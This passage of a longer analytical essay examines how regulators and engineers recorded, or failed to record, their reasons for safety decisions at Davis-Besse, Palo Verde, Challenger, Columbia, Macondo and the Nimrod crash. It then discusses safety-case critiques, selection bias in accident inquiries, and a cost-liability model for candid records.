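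| Principle | Slides, 30 November 2001 | Assessment, December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | Probably not met, if anyone inspected today | Met, because past inspections followed the industry code |
| Layers of protection | One of three barriers probably degraded | All three barriers intact and reliable |
| Safety margins | Probably reduced | Considerable, even with the largest cracks found at any similar plant |
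| Small increase in risk | Between about 1 in a million and 13 in 100,000 a year | Consistent with the guidelines |
| Monitoring | None until the inspection | Not addressed |

The staff may have had good reasons to change their answers, but GAO could not find them in the agency's records. As the second row shows, the NRC described all three barriers as intact in December 2002, nine months after FirstEnergy had found one of them eaten through. The NRC presumably meant to describe what the staff had believed when they made the decision, but the slides show that the staff thought at the time that one barrier was probably degraded.

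In a status report, also from 30 November, the regulator admitted that the risk could be "above the normally accepted guidelines" but judged that it would not unduly endanger the public. The later assessment did not include this admission. The slides and the status report are very brief, but they are the main evidence of how the account changed.

The e-mails in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* also show staff looking for reasons after the decision. FirstEnergy had claimed that a "dedicated operator" would cut the chance of core damage after a nozzle break by 17%. On 7 December, an NRC official reported that this person would have other duties and would not be a licensed operator. On 13 December, an NRC risk analyst wrote that he couldn't imagine the measure making a significant difference. On 19 December, a colleague wrote that a briefing and a checklist would minimise human error.

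This looks like bolstering, since the NRC had accepted the offer two weeks earlier and would have had to reopen that decision if the measure was worthless. But the critics chose which e-mails to quote, and the last writer may simply have disagreed with the analyst.

### The risk estimate

The NRC's estimate of the risk came from multiplying two numbers. The first was the chance that a nozzle would break and let the coolant escape, which the NRC put at 0.02 a year, or 1 in 50. The second was the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core, for which it used FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. The result is the extra risk of core damage from running with uninspected nozzles:

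- for a full year: 0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054, or 5.4 in 100,000
- for the 47 days from 31 December to 16 February: 0.000054 × 47/365 = 0.000007, or 7 in a million

The NRC's assessment gave the second figure as 5 in a million. According to a footnote in GAO's report, the agency treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4 in a million, and then reduced this to 5 to account for uncertainties. Rounding down is an odd way to allow for uncertainty, but the effect is small compared with the uncertainty in the 0.02.

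Davis-Besse's risk figures each exceeded the corresponding limit in NRC guidance. Under the guidance on licence changes, the agency would generally refuse a change that adds more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk of core damage. The figure for Davis-Besse was 5.4 in 100,000, more than five times that limit, and would have roughly doubled the plant's estimated risk from all causes. Separate guidance on relaxing a plant's technical specifications suggests a limit of 5 in 10 million on the total added probability, and the NRC's figure of 5 in a million was ten times that. The agency replied that this second limit applied only to decisions about how long equipment may be out of service, but GAO had included it because an NRC official said it had played a part.

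In its reply to GAO, the NRC called the yearly figure an "intermediate step". The plant was going to run for only about 13% of a year, so the agency counted the added risk for the rest of the year as zero and averaged over the whole year. This gave about 5 in a million a year, within the range the guidance allows after further analysis. The NRC argued that without the averaging, seven weeks of operation would appear as risky as a whole year.

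That is a reasonable objection to using the yearly figure alone, but GAO's consultants pointed out that averaging can make any short-lived risk look negligible if the period is long enough. They compared the NRC to a driver who goes 100 miles an hour for a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage for the rest, and claims an average speed of 10. Averaged over ten years, the risk from the same seven weeks would fall into the lowest category, which normally needs no further analysis.

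The timing matters more here than the mathematics. GAO found no evidence that anyone at the NRC had used the averaged figure before February 2004, by which time the auditors had challenged the original one. Several staff involved in the decision remembered the estimate as relatively high. The agency may have reasoned this way in 2001 without writing it down, or it may have found the argument later, and its records do not show which.

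### Where the 0.02 came from

The consultants interviewed about twelve people who had worked on the case and heard four different accounts of who had produced the 0.02 figure. The NRC's best reconstruction, given in February 2004, was that staff had started with FirstEnergy's method, made it more cautious by giving no credit for inspections that might have caught a crack, and arrived at 0.034 a year. An analyst had then lowered this to 0.02 to reflect a "best estimate".

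The reduced figure of 0.02 was still almost eight times FirstEnergy's own, so the NRC had not simply accepted what the owner said. But by the NRC's averaging method, the reduction brought the added risk over 47 days below the limit of 1 in 100,000. With the earlier figure of 0.034, even that method gives about 1.2 in 100,000. There may have been a sound technical reason for the change, and a dated note of two or three sentences could have recorded it.

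Officials also disagreed about how much the estimate had influenced them. One had wanted to order a shutdown because he thought the data were too poor for a good estimate. Others said they accepted the February date largely because of the estimate. Another said he had ignored it but thought many of his colleagues had relied on it. Sheron told the consultants it was a "calibration point" that would have mattered only if it had been wildly extreme.

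These accounts could all be true, since people in the same meeting can agree for different reasons. The experiments reviewed by Nisbett and Wilson suggest that some of the officials may also have been wrong about what had persuaded them. If each had written down a reason before the meeting, GAO would at least have known what they were prepared to say at the time.

### The dispute over money

In December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General reported that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Meserve (2003), then the NRC's chairman, replied for all five commissioners that this was wrong and that most of the Inspector General's findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the agency considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety, and that the relevant experts had been unanimous.

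Meserve also objected that it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise a decision about cracks because of corrosion that nobody knew about. This was a fair warning, given how strongly outcomes affected judgements in Fischhoff's experiments. But in his letter he also relied on the outcome, citing the later inspection, which had found cracks of the predicted size and type, as proof that the staff had judged correctly. The inspection was a good test of the prediction about cracks, but it could not show that the NRC was right to accept the risk of waiting.

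GAO searched the agency's records and found nothing to support or refute the charge of a financial motive. The two sides may have disagreed less than they appeared to. An official in the Inspector General's office told ENR, a construction and engineering magazine, that the office stood by its report but had not concluded that staff sacrificed public safety. Staff could have believed that both dates were safe enough and chosen the later one because it was cheaper for FirstEnergy. Reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners was one of the NRC's official goals, so staff could have recorded that reason without admitting to anything improper.

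It is still unknown whether the cost also made the staff more willing to believe that February was safe. A record written at the time would have helped only partly. Listing cost as a reason would have ended the argument about whether the staff had considered it, but otherwise the Inspector General could still have suspected them of leaving it out, as Chinese judges leave out the earlier rulings that influence them.

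Another dispute would have been much easier to settle. The director of the NRC's reactor office told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue the shutdown order, because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. According to Meserve, no senior staff member remembered him raising this doubt, and the commissioners had been sure the NRC would issue the order if FirstEnergy could not justify a delay. The Inspector General found that the agency's lawyers had approved the draft order. If the memo accompanying the draft had included one sentence about the director's doubt, the commissioners would have known about the problem while they could still act on it.

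### Whether a record would have changed the date

No one can know whether writing out the reasons in November 2001 would have led the NRC to insist on a December shutdown. The staff could have written a reasonable case for waiting, since they had predicted the cracks fairly well and did not expect them to grow much in seven weeks. Several staff members told GAO's consultants that industry, Congress and the commissioners were pressing the agency to keep plants running. That pressure could also have shaped reasons written before the decision.

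Even an honest record would have left out the main danger, which was corrosion. Staff did not include it in the risk estimate because they believed that leaking coolant would turn to steam at once and leave dry, harmless crystals. If they had listed this as an assumption, a colleague might have questioned it. An industry research institute had published tests in 1998 showing that boric acid could corrode hot steel quickly. When the consultants asked why the NRC had not considered these results, an official replied that the institute had never formally "submitted" them.

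An internal NRC memo from December 1994 concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but that this was not urgent because the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. That reasoning depends on knowing how long a nozzle has been leaking, and nobody at Davis-Besse knew that. The memo preserved the reasoning accurately for seven years, but it did not lead anyone to include corrosion in the 2001 estimate.

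Shutting down on 31 December would not have prevented the damage either. As the NRC pointed out, FirstEnergy would have found much the same hole. The earlier shutdown would have removed seven weeks of risk. A provisional NRC analysis in 2004 suggested that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the February shutdown.

GAO said it did not necessarily question the decision itself, partly because no accident had happened during the delay. The lack of an accident is weak evidence in the NRC's favour, because even if the real risk had been a thousand times the agency's estimate, the plant would still have had a better than 99% chance of avoiding an accident in those seven weeks.

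### New guidance on recording decisions

Meserve had accepted in January 2003 that staff should have documented the decision sooner, and he ordered changes. But when GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, the NRC at first disagreed, saying its existing rules were enough in the vast majority of cases.

The regulator later accepted that more guidance would be useful. According to GAO, it issued an instruction called LIC-504 in 2005 for urgent problems that its other procedures do not cover. The instruction emphasises documenting the analysis and its uncertainties in time for managers to act. That addresses the main failure at Davis-Besse, where the explanation came too late to inform the decision.

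GAO now lists all five of its recommendations as implemented, which means the NRC took the steps GAO had asked for, such as writing the instruction. The listing does not show how often staff follow the instruction, and the guidance in force in 2001 had already required them to document their decisions.

### A formal dissent at Palo Verde

NRC staff who disagree with a decision can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of at least three people reviews the objection and reports to a senior manager, who makes the final decision. The objector can nominate one member of the panel. The process produces a written objection and a written reply, which the three people who objected to the Davis-Besse extension did not get from their meeting.

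Troy Pruett, who oversaw the NRC's plant inspectors in one of its four regions, used this process after an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The reactor had two of these generators, and its licence allowed it to run for 10 days with only one working. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and the NRC approved both requests. Pruett argued that the approvals departed from the agency's regulations, procedures and usual practice.

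The panel reported in June 2017. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, goes through its 18 observations. He is a long-standing critic of the agency and adds his own commentary, but several of the observations he reports concern what staff had written down:

- The first approval did not document its basis well enough in several areas. These included the choice of 21 days and how staff had assessed whether the same fault could disable the second generator.
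- The second approval required the plant to shut down if workers found that the fault could affect the second generator. The first contained no such condition, and staff could not adequately explain why.
- NRC guidance told staff not to review requests for more than 14 days with a generator out of service. The panel recommended that they document and justify any departure from such guidance.
- Neither approval discussed the earlier cases that the owner had cited, although the NRC's own procedure called for this.

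The missing condition is like the 1 litre a minute limit in the valve example. Without it, the plant had permission to run for 21 days but no written commitment to stop if the most worrying explanation for the explosion turned out to be true.

Reviewers could identify these gaps because staff had written a safety evaluation for each approval. At Davis-Besse, GAO had to work out the reasoning from interviews, slides and an assessment that the agency wrote a year late. Reviewers could also compare the Palo Verde evaluations with an earlier decision. In 2015, the NRC had refused a request from the owner of another plant, D.C. Cook, to run for up to 65 days with one generator out of service. The panel could find no difference between the two requests, yet staff had cited the same guidance in refusing one and approving the other.

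However, the written evaluations did not stop the NRC from approving the requests, and Pruett's dissent came too late to influence those approvals. A majority of the panel, though not all of it, agreed that the approvals were right. NRC management had chosen three of the four members, so the majority's view is not strong independent support.

Lochbaum finds it baffling that the panel listed so many faults but still rejected Pruett's conclusion. This is less strange than he suggests, because staff can explain a sound decision badly. But the panel also found faults in how the risk was assessed. The owner had assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service for testing or maintenance, and the NRC had not independently checked the owner's risk figures before the first approval.

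The panel also recommended that the NRC review significant or unusual approvals before using them as precedents. Otherwise, an owner with a broken generator could cite Palo Verde to justify keeping a plant running, or an NRC reviewer could cite D.C. Cook to refuse such a request.

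## Accident inquiries and safety documents in space flight, oil and military aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a year to write down why the Davis-Besse nuclear plant could keep running. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, the company that made its booster rockets signed its reasons for launching, but only after its managers had overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

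### A signed case for launching Challenger

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the boosters' segments. On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber and make it seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

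The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct what followed. In a telephone conference that began at about 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting to launch until the O-rings reached 53°F. That was their lowest temperature on any previous flight, and more soot had leaked past the first ring on that flight than on any other. George Hardy, a manager at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

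Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers worked out the reasons for launching. Boisjoly testified that nobody asked him to contribute to the final version. Joe Kilminster, one of the four, read the reasons to NASA from a notepad. Hardy asked for a written copy, and Kilminster signed one and faxed it.

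The fax is a contemporaneous record, since Kilminster signed it before anyone knew the outcome. He also acknowledged the risk fairly openly in it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed*, he acknowledged that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on any earlier flight and that the first ring might seal more slowly. He called the temperature data "not conclusive" and wrote that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Three years earlier, NASA had concluded that it could not count on the second ring, because the joint could open slightly at ignition. Kilminster argued that the gas would reach the second ring before the joint opened.

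But he did not mention Lund's original recommendation or the engineers who still agreed with it, and he set no minimum temperature. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had expected his company to give a limit of 40°F. In notes that the Presidential Commission published, he wrote that he was surprised to find none. Evidence that is "not conclusive" is as good a reason to wait as to launch, and to set a limit the managers would have had to decide how cold was too cold.

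Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and could not. Brian Sheron shifted the burden of proof in the same way at Davis-Besse with his second question, whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe. If Kilminster had written at the top of the page which claim the evidence had to support, someone might have noticed the change.

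### How NASA managers used the fax

At about 5 a.m., Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, told William Lucas, the director of their NASA centre, about the discussion and showed him the fax. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F. When the Commission asked why he had not passed this on to the officials in charge of the launch, he replied that he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the temperature would not be a significant problem. Reinartz had also told him that Thiokol and NASA were unanimous. The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections.

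The fax therefore made it easier to treat a disputed decision as settled. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known nearly all the engineers opposed the launch, and the launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F. Both spoke after seven people had died, so hindsight may have made them more certain. Even so, one sentence about the dissent would have given Lucas a reason to ask questions.

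It is still unclear how many engineers objected. A Thiokol official told the Los Angeles Times that 15 had remained opposed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision for years, counted 15 working engineers on the call, seven of whom opposed the launch. Boisjoly remembered only himself and Thompson continuing to argue "vigorously". Some of the others may have silently agreed with them. When Kilminster had finished reading, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Writing down each engineer's name with a yes or no would have taken a few minutes.

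Older paperwork helped the Commission check what people said afterwards. Mulloy testified that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and that it was in the readiness reviews for the flight. The Commission searched several inches of paper and found no mention of it. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 after earlier O-ring damage, and Mulloy had waived it six times in a row without the most senior officials knowing.

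McDonald's notes are less reliable than their heading, "Notes from January 27, 1986", suggests. He marked several attributions "(I think)", and he evidently wrote at least part of them after that night. In a postscript dated 13 February, he reported finding in his suit pocket a piece of paper he had written on when Thiokol gave its final recommendation. He also recorded that the fax arrived at 11:27 p.m., while the Commission's chronology has Kilminster sending it at 11:45, though the discrepancy is harmless here.

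### What Vaughan found in the archive

The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice at NASA's urging to please a major customer. Many people also believed that managers under pressure to launch had broken rules and knowingly risked the crew's lives. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, writes that she began with much the same view. She was looking for a case of organisational misconduct and chose Challenger because the Commission had reported rule violations.

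The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents on the boosters and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the interviewees had never testified in public. Vaughan put the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985 in chronological order and compared what people later said about them with the documents they had produced at the time. In the thirteenth month, she found that the three most controversial "violations" had followed NASA's rules.

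At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that staff could issue only after an extra review and an engineering assessment, but commission members assumed that Mulloy was ignoring constraints when he waived them. Commission member Richard Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA's procedures required engineers to judge whether each remaining risk was acceptable.

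She also traced a 1977 memo by the technician Leon Ray. According to the Commission, Ray had called the booster design "unacceptable" in it. In the original, he wrote that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and listed ways to fix it. He later joined a team that carried out those fixes.

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. Engineers would find O-ring damage after a flight, analyse it and judge it acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, that judgement became a precedent for accepting the same damage again, and later for accepting more. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who opposed the launch had written many of the earlier assessments themselves. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly reproduces a chart from early 1985 with the conclusions about the 53°F flight. The chart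 lists two findings, that cold had made leakage past the first ring more likely and that the next flight could behave in the same way, above the verdict "Condition is acceptable".

NASA therefore had many dated, signed reasons on record, but these did not stop its standards from declining. They may even have contributed to the decline, because engineers could cite earlier approvals. Vaughan also describes how thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. In her view, this explains why senior officials did not understand the problem, without assuming that anyone hid it.

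Her account is persuasive about the years before the launch, where she relies mostly on documents written before the accident. Her defence of what happened on the final night is weaker, because the fax followed the rules but gave only one side of a divided meeting. She sent her draft to the people involved and reports that only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

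The archive was much more useful to Vaughan than it had been to NASA. She could correct a presidential commission because engineers had written down their reasons before anyone knew the outcome. But she needed years to learn what their words meant. The commission had three months, and a regulator reading a file the morning after a decision has even less time.

### Columbia and an inherited rationale

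Seventeen years later, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another crew of seven. In a case study, NASA (2013) attributes the breakup to a piece of insulating foam, roughly two feet long, that fell off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour.

Foam had been falling off the shuttle's external tank for years, although the design requirements did not allow it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how managers came to treat these losses as a maintenance problem instead of a danger to flight. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster during mission STS-112. NASA had to decide whether the next shuttle could fly before anyone had found and fixed the cause.

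The tank's managers presented a written rationale for flying. They argued that nobody had changed how workers applied the foam and that lost foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights, and they concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". NASA accepted this, flew the next mission safely, and then launched Columbia before it had resolved the question of foam loss.

All three claims could have been true without the risk being small. Like a plant's long record without failures, 112 safe flights were only modest evidence of safety. Even if foam had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, NASA had about a one in three chance of completing that many flights safely. The lack of change was a reason to continue only if the original risk was acceptable, and NASA did not have a good basis for saying it was. The Board's first finding about the foam, as listed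 in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, was that NASA did not fully understand what caused the foam to come off.

On 21 January 2003, five days into Columbia's flight, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, looked at the rationale again and wrote to the head of the shuttle programme that it "was lousy then and still is". This is strong evidence that at least one senior manager thought the rationale was poor, because she wrote it before anyone knew that the wing had a hole in it. She may not have been worried about Columbia, though. The Board thought her attention had already moved to the next mission, which NASA would have had to delay if the rationale failed.

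Spaceflight Now reports that engineers and contractors also circulated emails that week with early opinions about how well the wing's leading edge would withstand foam, which may have encouraged the belief that the strike was harmless. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who wanted photographs of the wing, wrote an email calling the refusal to request them "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, so the managers could not have acted on it, although investigators could quote it later.

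A rationale written for one mission should probably expire when that mission ends, so that someone has to rewrite it for the next one and state what the organisation has learned since. This would not have explained the foam loss to NASA, but staff would have found it harder to write "the cause is still unknown" a second time than to leave it out of a file that nobody reopened.

### What counts as a problem

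Whether anyone has to write reasons can depend on how staff classify an event. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme in 1986, told the Challenger commission that the booster team had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly. It therefore never entered the log of problems that his office had to review and close. In 2002, NASA likewise chose not to classify the foam strike on STS-112 as an "in-flight anomaly".

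NASA's 311-page investigation report on Boeing's Starliner capsule, outlined by Michigan Public (2026), raises a similar issue. Several thrusters failed in June 2024 as Starliner carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. After months of deliberation, NASA and Boeing brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule nine months after they had expected to arrive at the station.

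NASA did not formally classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until it released the report in February 2026. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports that the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, counted this delay among NASA's mistakes. He also told reporters that the most troubling failure was one of "decision-making and leadership", not hardware, according to Scientific American.

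The delay probably made the investigation harder. Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation* reports that NASA set up the investigating team in 2025, so its members began work at least six months after the thrusters failed. By then, witnesses knew that the crew had survived and that NASA had chosen not to bring them home in Starliner. A few lines recording why an event does *not* count as an anomaly or a mishap would let later readers examine that decision, instead of finding only that a form is missing.

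### Late changes at the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The national commission that President Obama appointed reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that BP had reviewed the original well design carefully and had a formal process for approving changes to it. But changes to drilling procedures in the days and weeks before the blowout usually did not go through a comparable process.

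BP's engineers rewrote their plan for temporarily sealing the well several times in the week before the blowout. They changed the order in which the crew would test the well, replace heavy drilling mud with seawater and set a cement plug. Removing the mud before setting the plug took away weight that was holding back the oil and gas. The commission found that the team had made such decisions ad hoc, without formal risk analysis or review by the company's experts.

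The team did leave informal records. Halliburton, the cement contractor, had run computer models suggesting that BP needed more than the six centralisers it planned to use. Centralisers hold a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP sent 15 more to the rig, then decided not to install them, partly because the team believed they were the wrong type. One engineer wrote in an email, "who cares, it's done, end of story", and added that it would probably be fine.

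Readers tend to see recklessness in that email, perhaps unfairly. People write carelessly to colleagues even about decisions they have thought about, and the commission could not establish that more centralisers would have prevented the blowout. A short form stating why the team rejected the extra centralisers and how it would check the cement without them would have been fairer to the engineers and more useful to the rig crew.

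A separate form for each change might still not have revealed the main danger, which was the changes' combined effect. The commission listed a series of decisions that had increased the risk, many of which also saved time. A manager could have accepted each one alone. To show the combined effect, engineers would have had to record on each form which earlier changes the new one depended on. For example, an engineer who wanted to remove the mud early would have had to note that the well's safety now depended on cement that nobody had fully tested.

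### Nimrod's safety case

A safety case takes far more work to prepare than a form. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet shortly before the accident, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

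Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined this work for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had identified "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer at the handover meetings. The ministry's project team and QinetiQ, its independent adviser, failed to catch the problem.

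This is worse than having no document, because once the ministry had accepted the safety case, the people responsible for the aircraft had less reason to look for the danger themselves. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He knew where the fire had started when he wrote this, so he may have overestimated how easily others would have found it. But the hot duct and the fuel pipes had been close together for decades, and the purpose of the safety case was to look for such combinations.

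Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to read and less dependent on outside consultants, with more input from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. With the new name, authors would at least know to look for risks before arguing that they are acceptable.

### Whether safety cases can find danger

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to read ambiguous evidence as support. Bolstering can worsen this confirmation bias once a company has committed itself to the system. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe, starting early enough in the design to change it. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases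 reduce accidents.

Her argument fits the study by Arkes and colleagues, in which neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias when they argued for every diagnosis. But that study measured how people judged a case after learning the answer, so it is only indirect evidence about engineers looking for faults in a new design.

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes the broader problem of safety activities that increase people's confidence but cannot reveal that anything is wrong. It helps to ask, before starting, what result would make everyone less confident. If the manager with the leaking valve asks the supplier only to confirm that such valves tolerate small leaks, almost any reply will be reassuring, but a test at full pressure could produce a reading above 1 litre a minute. Hardy's request for a written copy of Thiokol's reasons had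 the same weakness as the letter to the supplier, because Thiokol had already announced its new recommendation.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae argue in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022) that written safety documents can also replace the action they describe. An organisation can record a hazard, assign it to someone and set a review date, and the hazard will look managed although nothing physical has changed. After foam fell from the shuttle's tank in October 2002, for example, NASA assigned the task of finding a cause and a remedy, but flew two more missions before the task was finished.

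Defenders of safety cases reply that critics are describing bad ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, accept that confirmation bias is a danger and propose that anyone writing a safety case should have to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each. A defeater for Kilminster's claim about the second O-ring would have been NASA's earlier conclusion that the ring was unreliable. Supporters also argue that a company has to understand its system to write a safety case, but can satisfy a regulator's checklist without understanding it.

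Both sides want someone to look hard for ways the system could fail, but they disagree about whether people seeking approval can do that honestly. Defeaters are a sensible addition, but an author under pressure can choose weak ones. Having a separate team write them would make this less likely. Researchers could test the idea by planting known faults in a design, asking some teams to argue that it is safe and others that it is dangerous, and counting the faults each group finds.

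### What accident inquiries leave out

People usually investigate decisions that went badly, and this can hide patterns as well as create them. During the call about Challenger, the participants compared flights on which the O-rings had suffered damage. One had been at 53°F and another at 75°F, so the data seemed to say little about temperature. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without damage:

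| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

With the undamaged flights included, the pattern is fairly clear. Damage occurred on every cold flight but on only 15% of the warmer ones.

Accident inquiries usually examine only decisions that were followed by accidents. An investigator who finds a vague, one-sided rationale behind an accident does not know how many equally poor rationales came before safe flights. Suppose that nine in ten safety files in an industry are weak, and that the quality of the file has no effect on accidents. Four accidents chosen at random would still all have weak files about 66% of the time. If only three in ten files were weak, the chance would be less than 1%. Investigators rarely know how common weak files are in their industry.

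The four accidents here are not a random sample either. Writers on safety documents discuss Challenger and Nimrod so often partly because the documents in those cases were so poor. An accident that followed a thorough, balanced record would make a less memorable lesson, and investigators might look elsewhere for its cause.

Hindsight can also affect which witnesses investigators hear. According to Vaughan, the Commission called the seven engineers who had opposed the Challenger launch but not those who had supported it. This made the decision look simpler than it had seemed to the people on the call. She also noticed that the Commission requested charts only for the boosters, so it missed that the charts for parts that had worked contained the same phrases.

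Later inquiries are not fully independent of earlier ones. Vaughan worked for the board that investigated Columbia and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*. The board found strong similarities with Challenger, which seems to confirm her theory. The similarities may well be real, but the findings of an investigator who had never read her book would have been a better test of them.

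Inquiries are more reliable on narrower questions, such as who read a document and what they did next. Lucas's testimony about the fax does not depend on how common such faxes were. To find out whether better records prevent accidents, researchers would also need files from ordinary decisions, graded by people who do not know the outcomes. Mulloy's six waivers would be a good place to start, because all six flights returned safely.

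## What operators and regulators gain and lose by writing reasons down

In the valve example, the manager admits in the first entry that nobody knows the leak rate at full pressure. That admission could prompt a test, but if the valve later fails and people are hurt, their lawyer can read it to a jury. A company has to weigh both possibilities when deciding how candid its records should be.

### When a candid record pays

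For the company, a candid record is worth keeping if

V > C + p × L

V is what the record is worth to the decision, C is the cost of writing and storing it, and p is the chance of an accident. L is the net extra liability the company would expect after an accident because the record exists. It is net because a record can also save money in court by showing that the company took care.

The numbers in this example and in the table below are invented. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the record adds a net $150 million in liability after an accident, and keeping it costs $0.1 million, then the record has to be worth more than 0.1 + 0.01 × 150 = $1.6 million. If a regulator fines companies $2 million for a missing record and succeeds half the time, going without one costs $1 million on average, so the record only has to be worth more than $0.6 million.

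| Situation | What the record must be worth to the decision |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.6 million |
| $2 million fine for a missing record, imposed half the time | $0.6 million |
| Chance of an accident is 5% | $7.6 million |
| Net extra liability is only $15 million | $0.25 million |
| Record saves $50 million in court after an accident | Nothing; it pays for itself |

Companies need to expect the most benefit before they will record their reasons for the riskiest decisions, which are the ones a regulator would most like to see explained. A record may also be worth more for these decisions because there is more risk to remove, but the company has to believe that before it writes anything.

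Suppose an accident would cost the company $1 billion, with or without a record. To be worth $1.6 million, the record has to reduce the chance of an accident by roughly 0.15 percentage points, from 1% to 0.85%. That seems achievable for a record that prompts someone to run a test, but not for one written two days after the decision, which can add liability without improving the decision.

The public should want far more records than the company does. Most of the extra liability is money the company pays to the people it harmed, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole. If the accident would cause $10 billion in total damage, a record that costs $100,000 only has to cut the chance of the accident by 0.001 percentage points to be worth the money.

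A fine for missing records closes less of this gap than it appears to in the table, because the company can also avoid the fine by writing a bland record that lists the reasons for running the plant and omits the doubts. If the bland record costs the same $0.1 million and adds nothing to the company's liability, a candid record is the better choice only if it is worth $1.5 million more. Raising the fine to $20 million would not change that. The regulator would have to penalise missing content, such as rejected options or an engineer's objection, and would need a way to find out what was missing.

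### How juries treat a company that weighed the risk

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and come on top of compensation, against General Motors after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) attributes the award partly to the company's having compared the risk of burn injuries with the cost of changing the design. A company may end up paying less than the jury awards, since judges can reduce the amount and the parties can settle, but company lawyers are likely to remember an award this large.

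To find out whether jurors generally react this way, Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a car accident case to decide. The versions differed in whether the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand and in the kind of analysis it had done. Even a sound analysis did not make people less likely to award punitive damages. When the company had put a higher value on a human life, as government agencies do, the awards went up. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, in which a starting number pulls later estimates towards it.

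It is less clear whether analysis made punishment more likely. An abstract of the working paper reports that analysis raised the frequency of punitive awards, while the abstract published with *Corporate Risk Analysis* says only that it did not reduce their likelihood. In the model, the first version means that L is positive, and the second is compatible with an L of about zero. Neither gives companies reason to expect that analysis will protect them.

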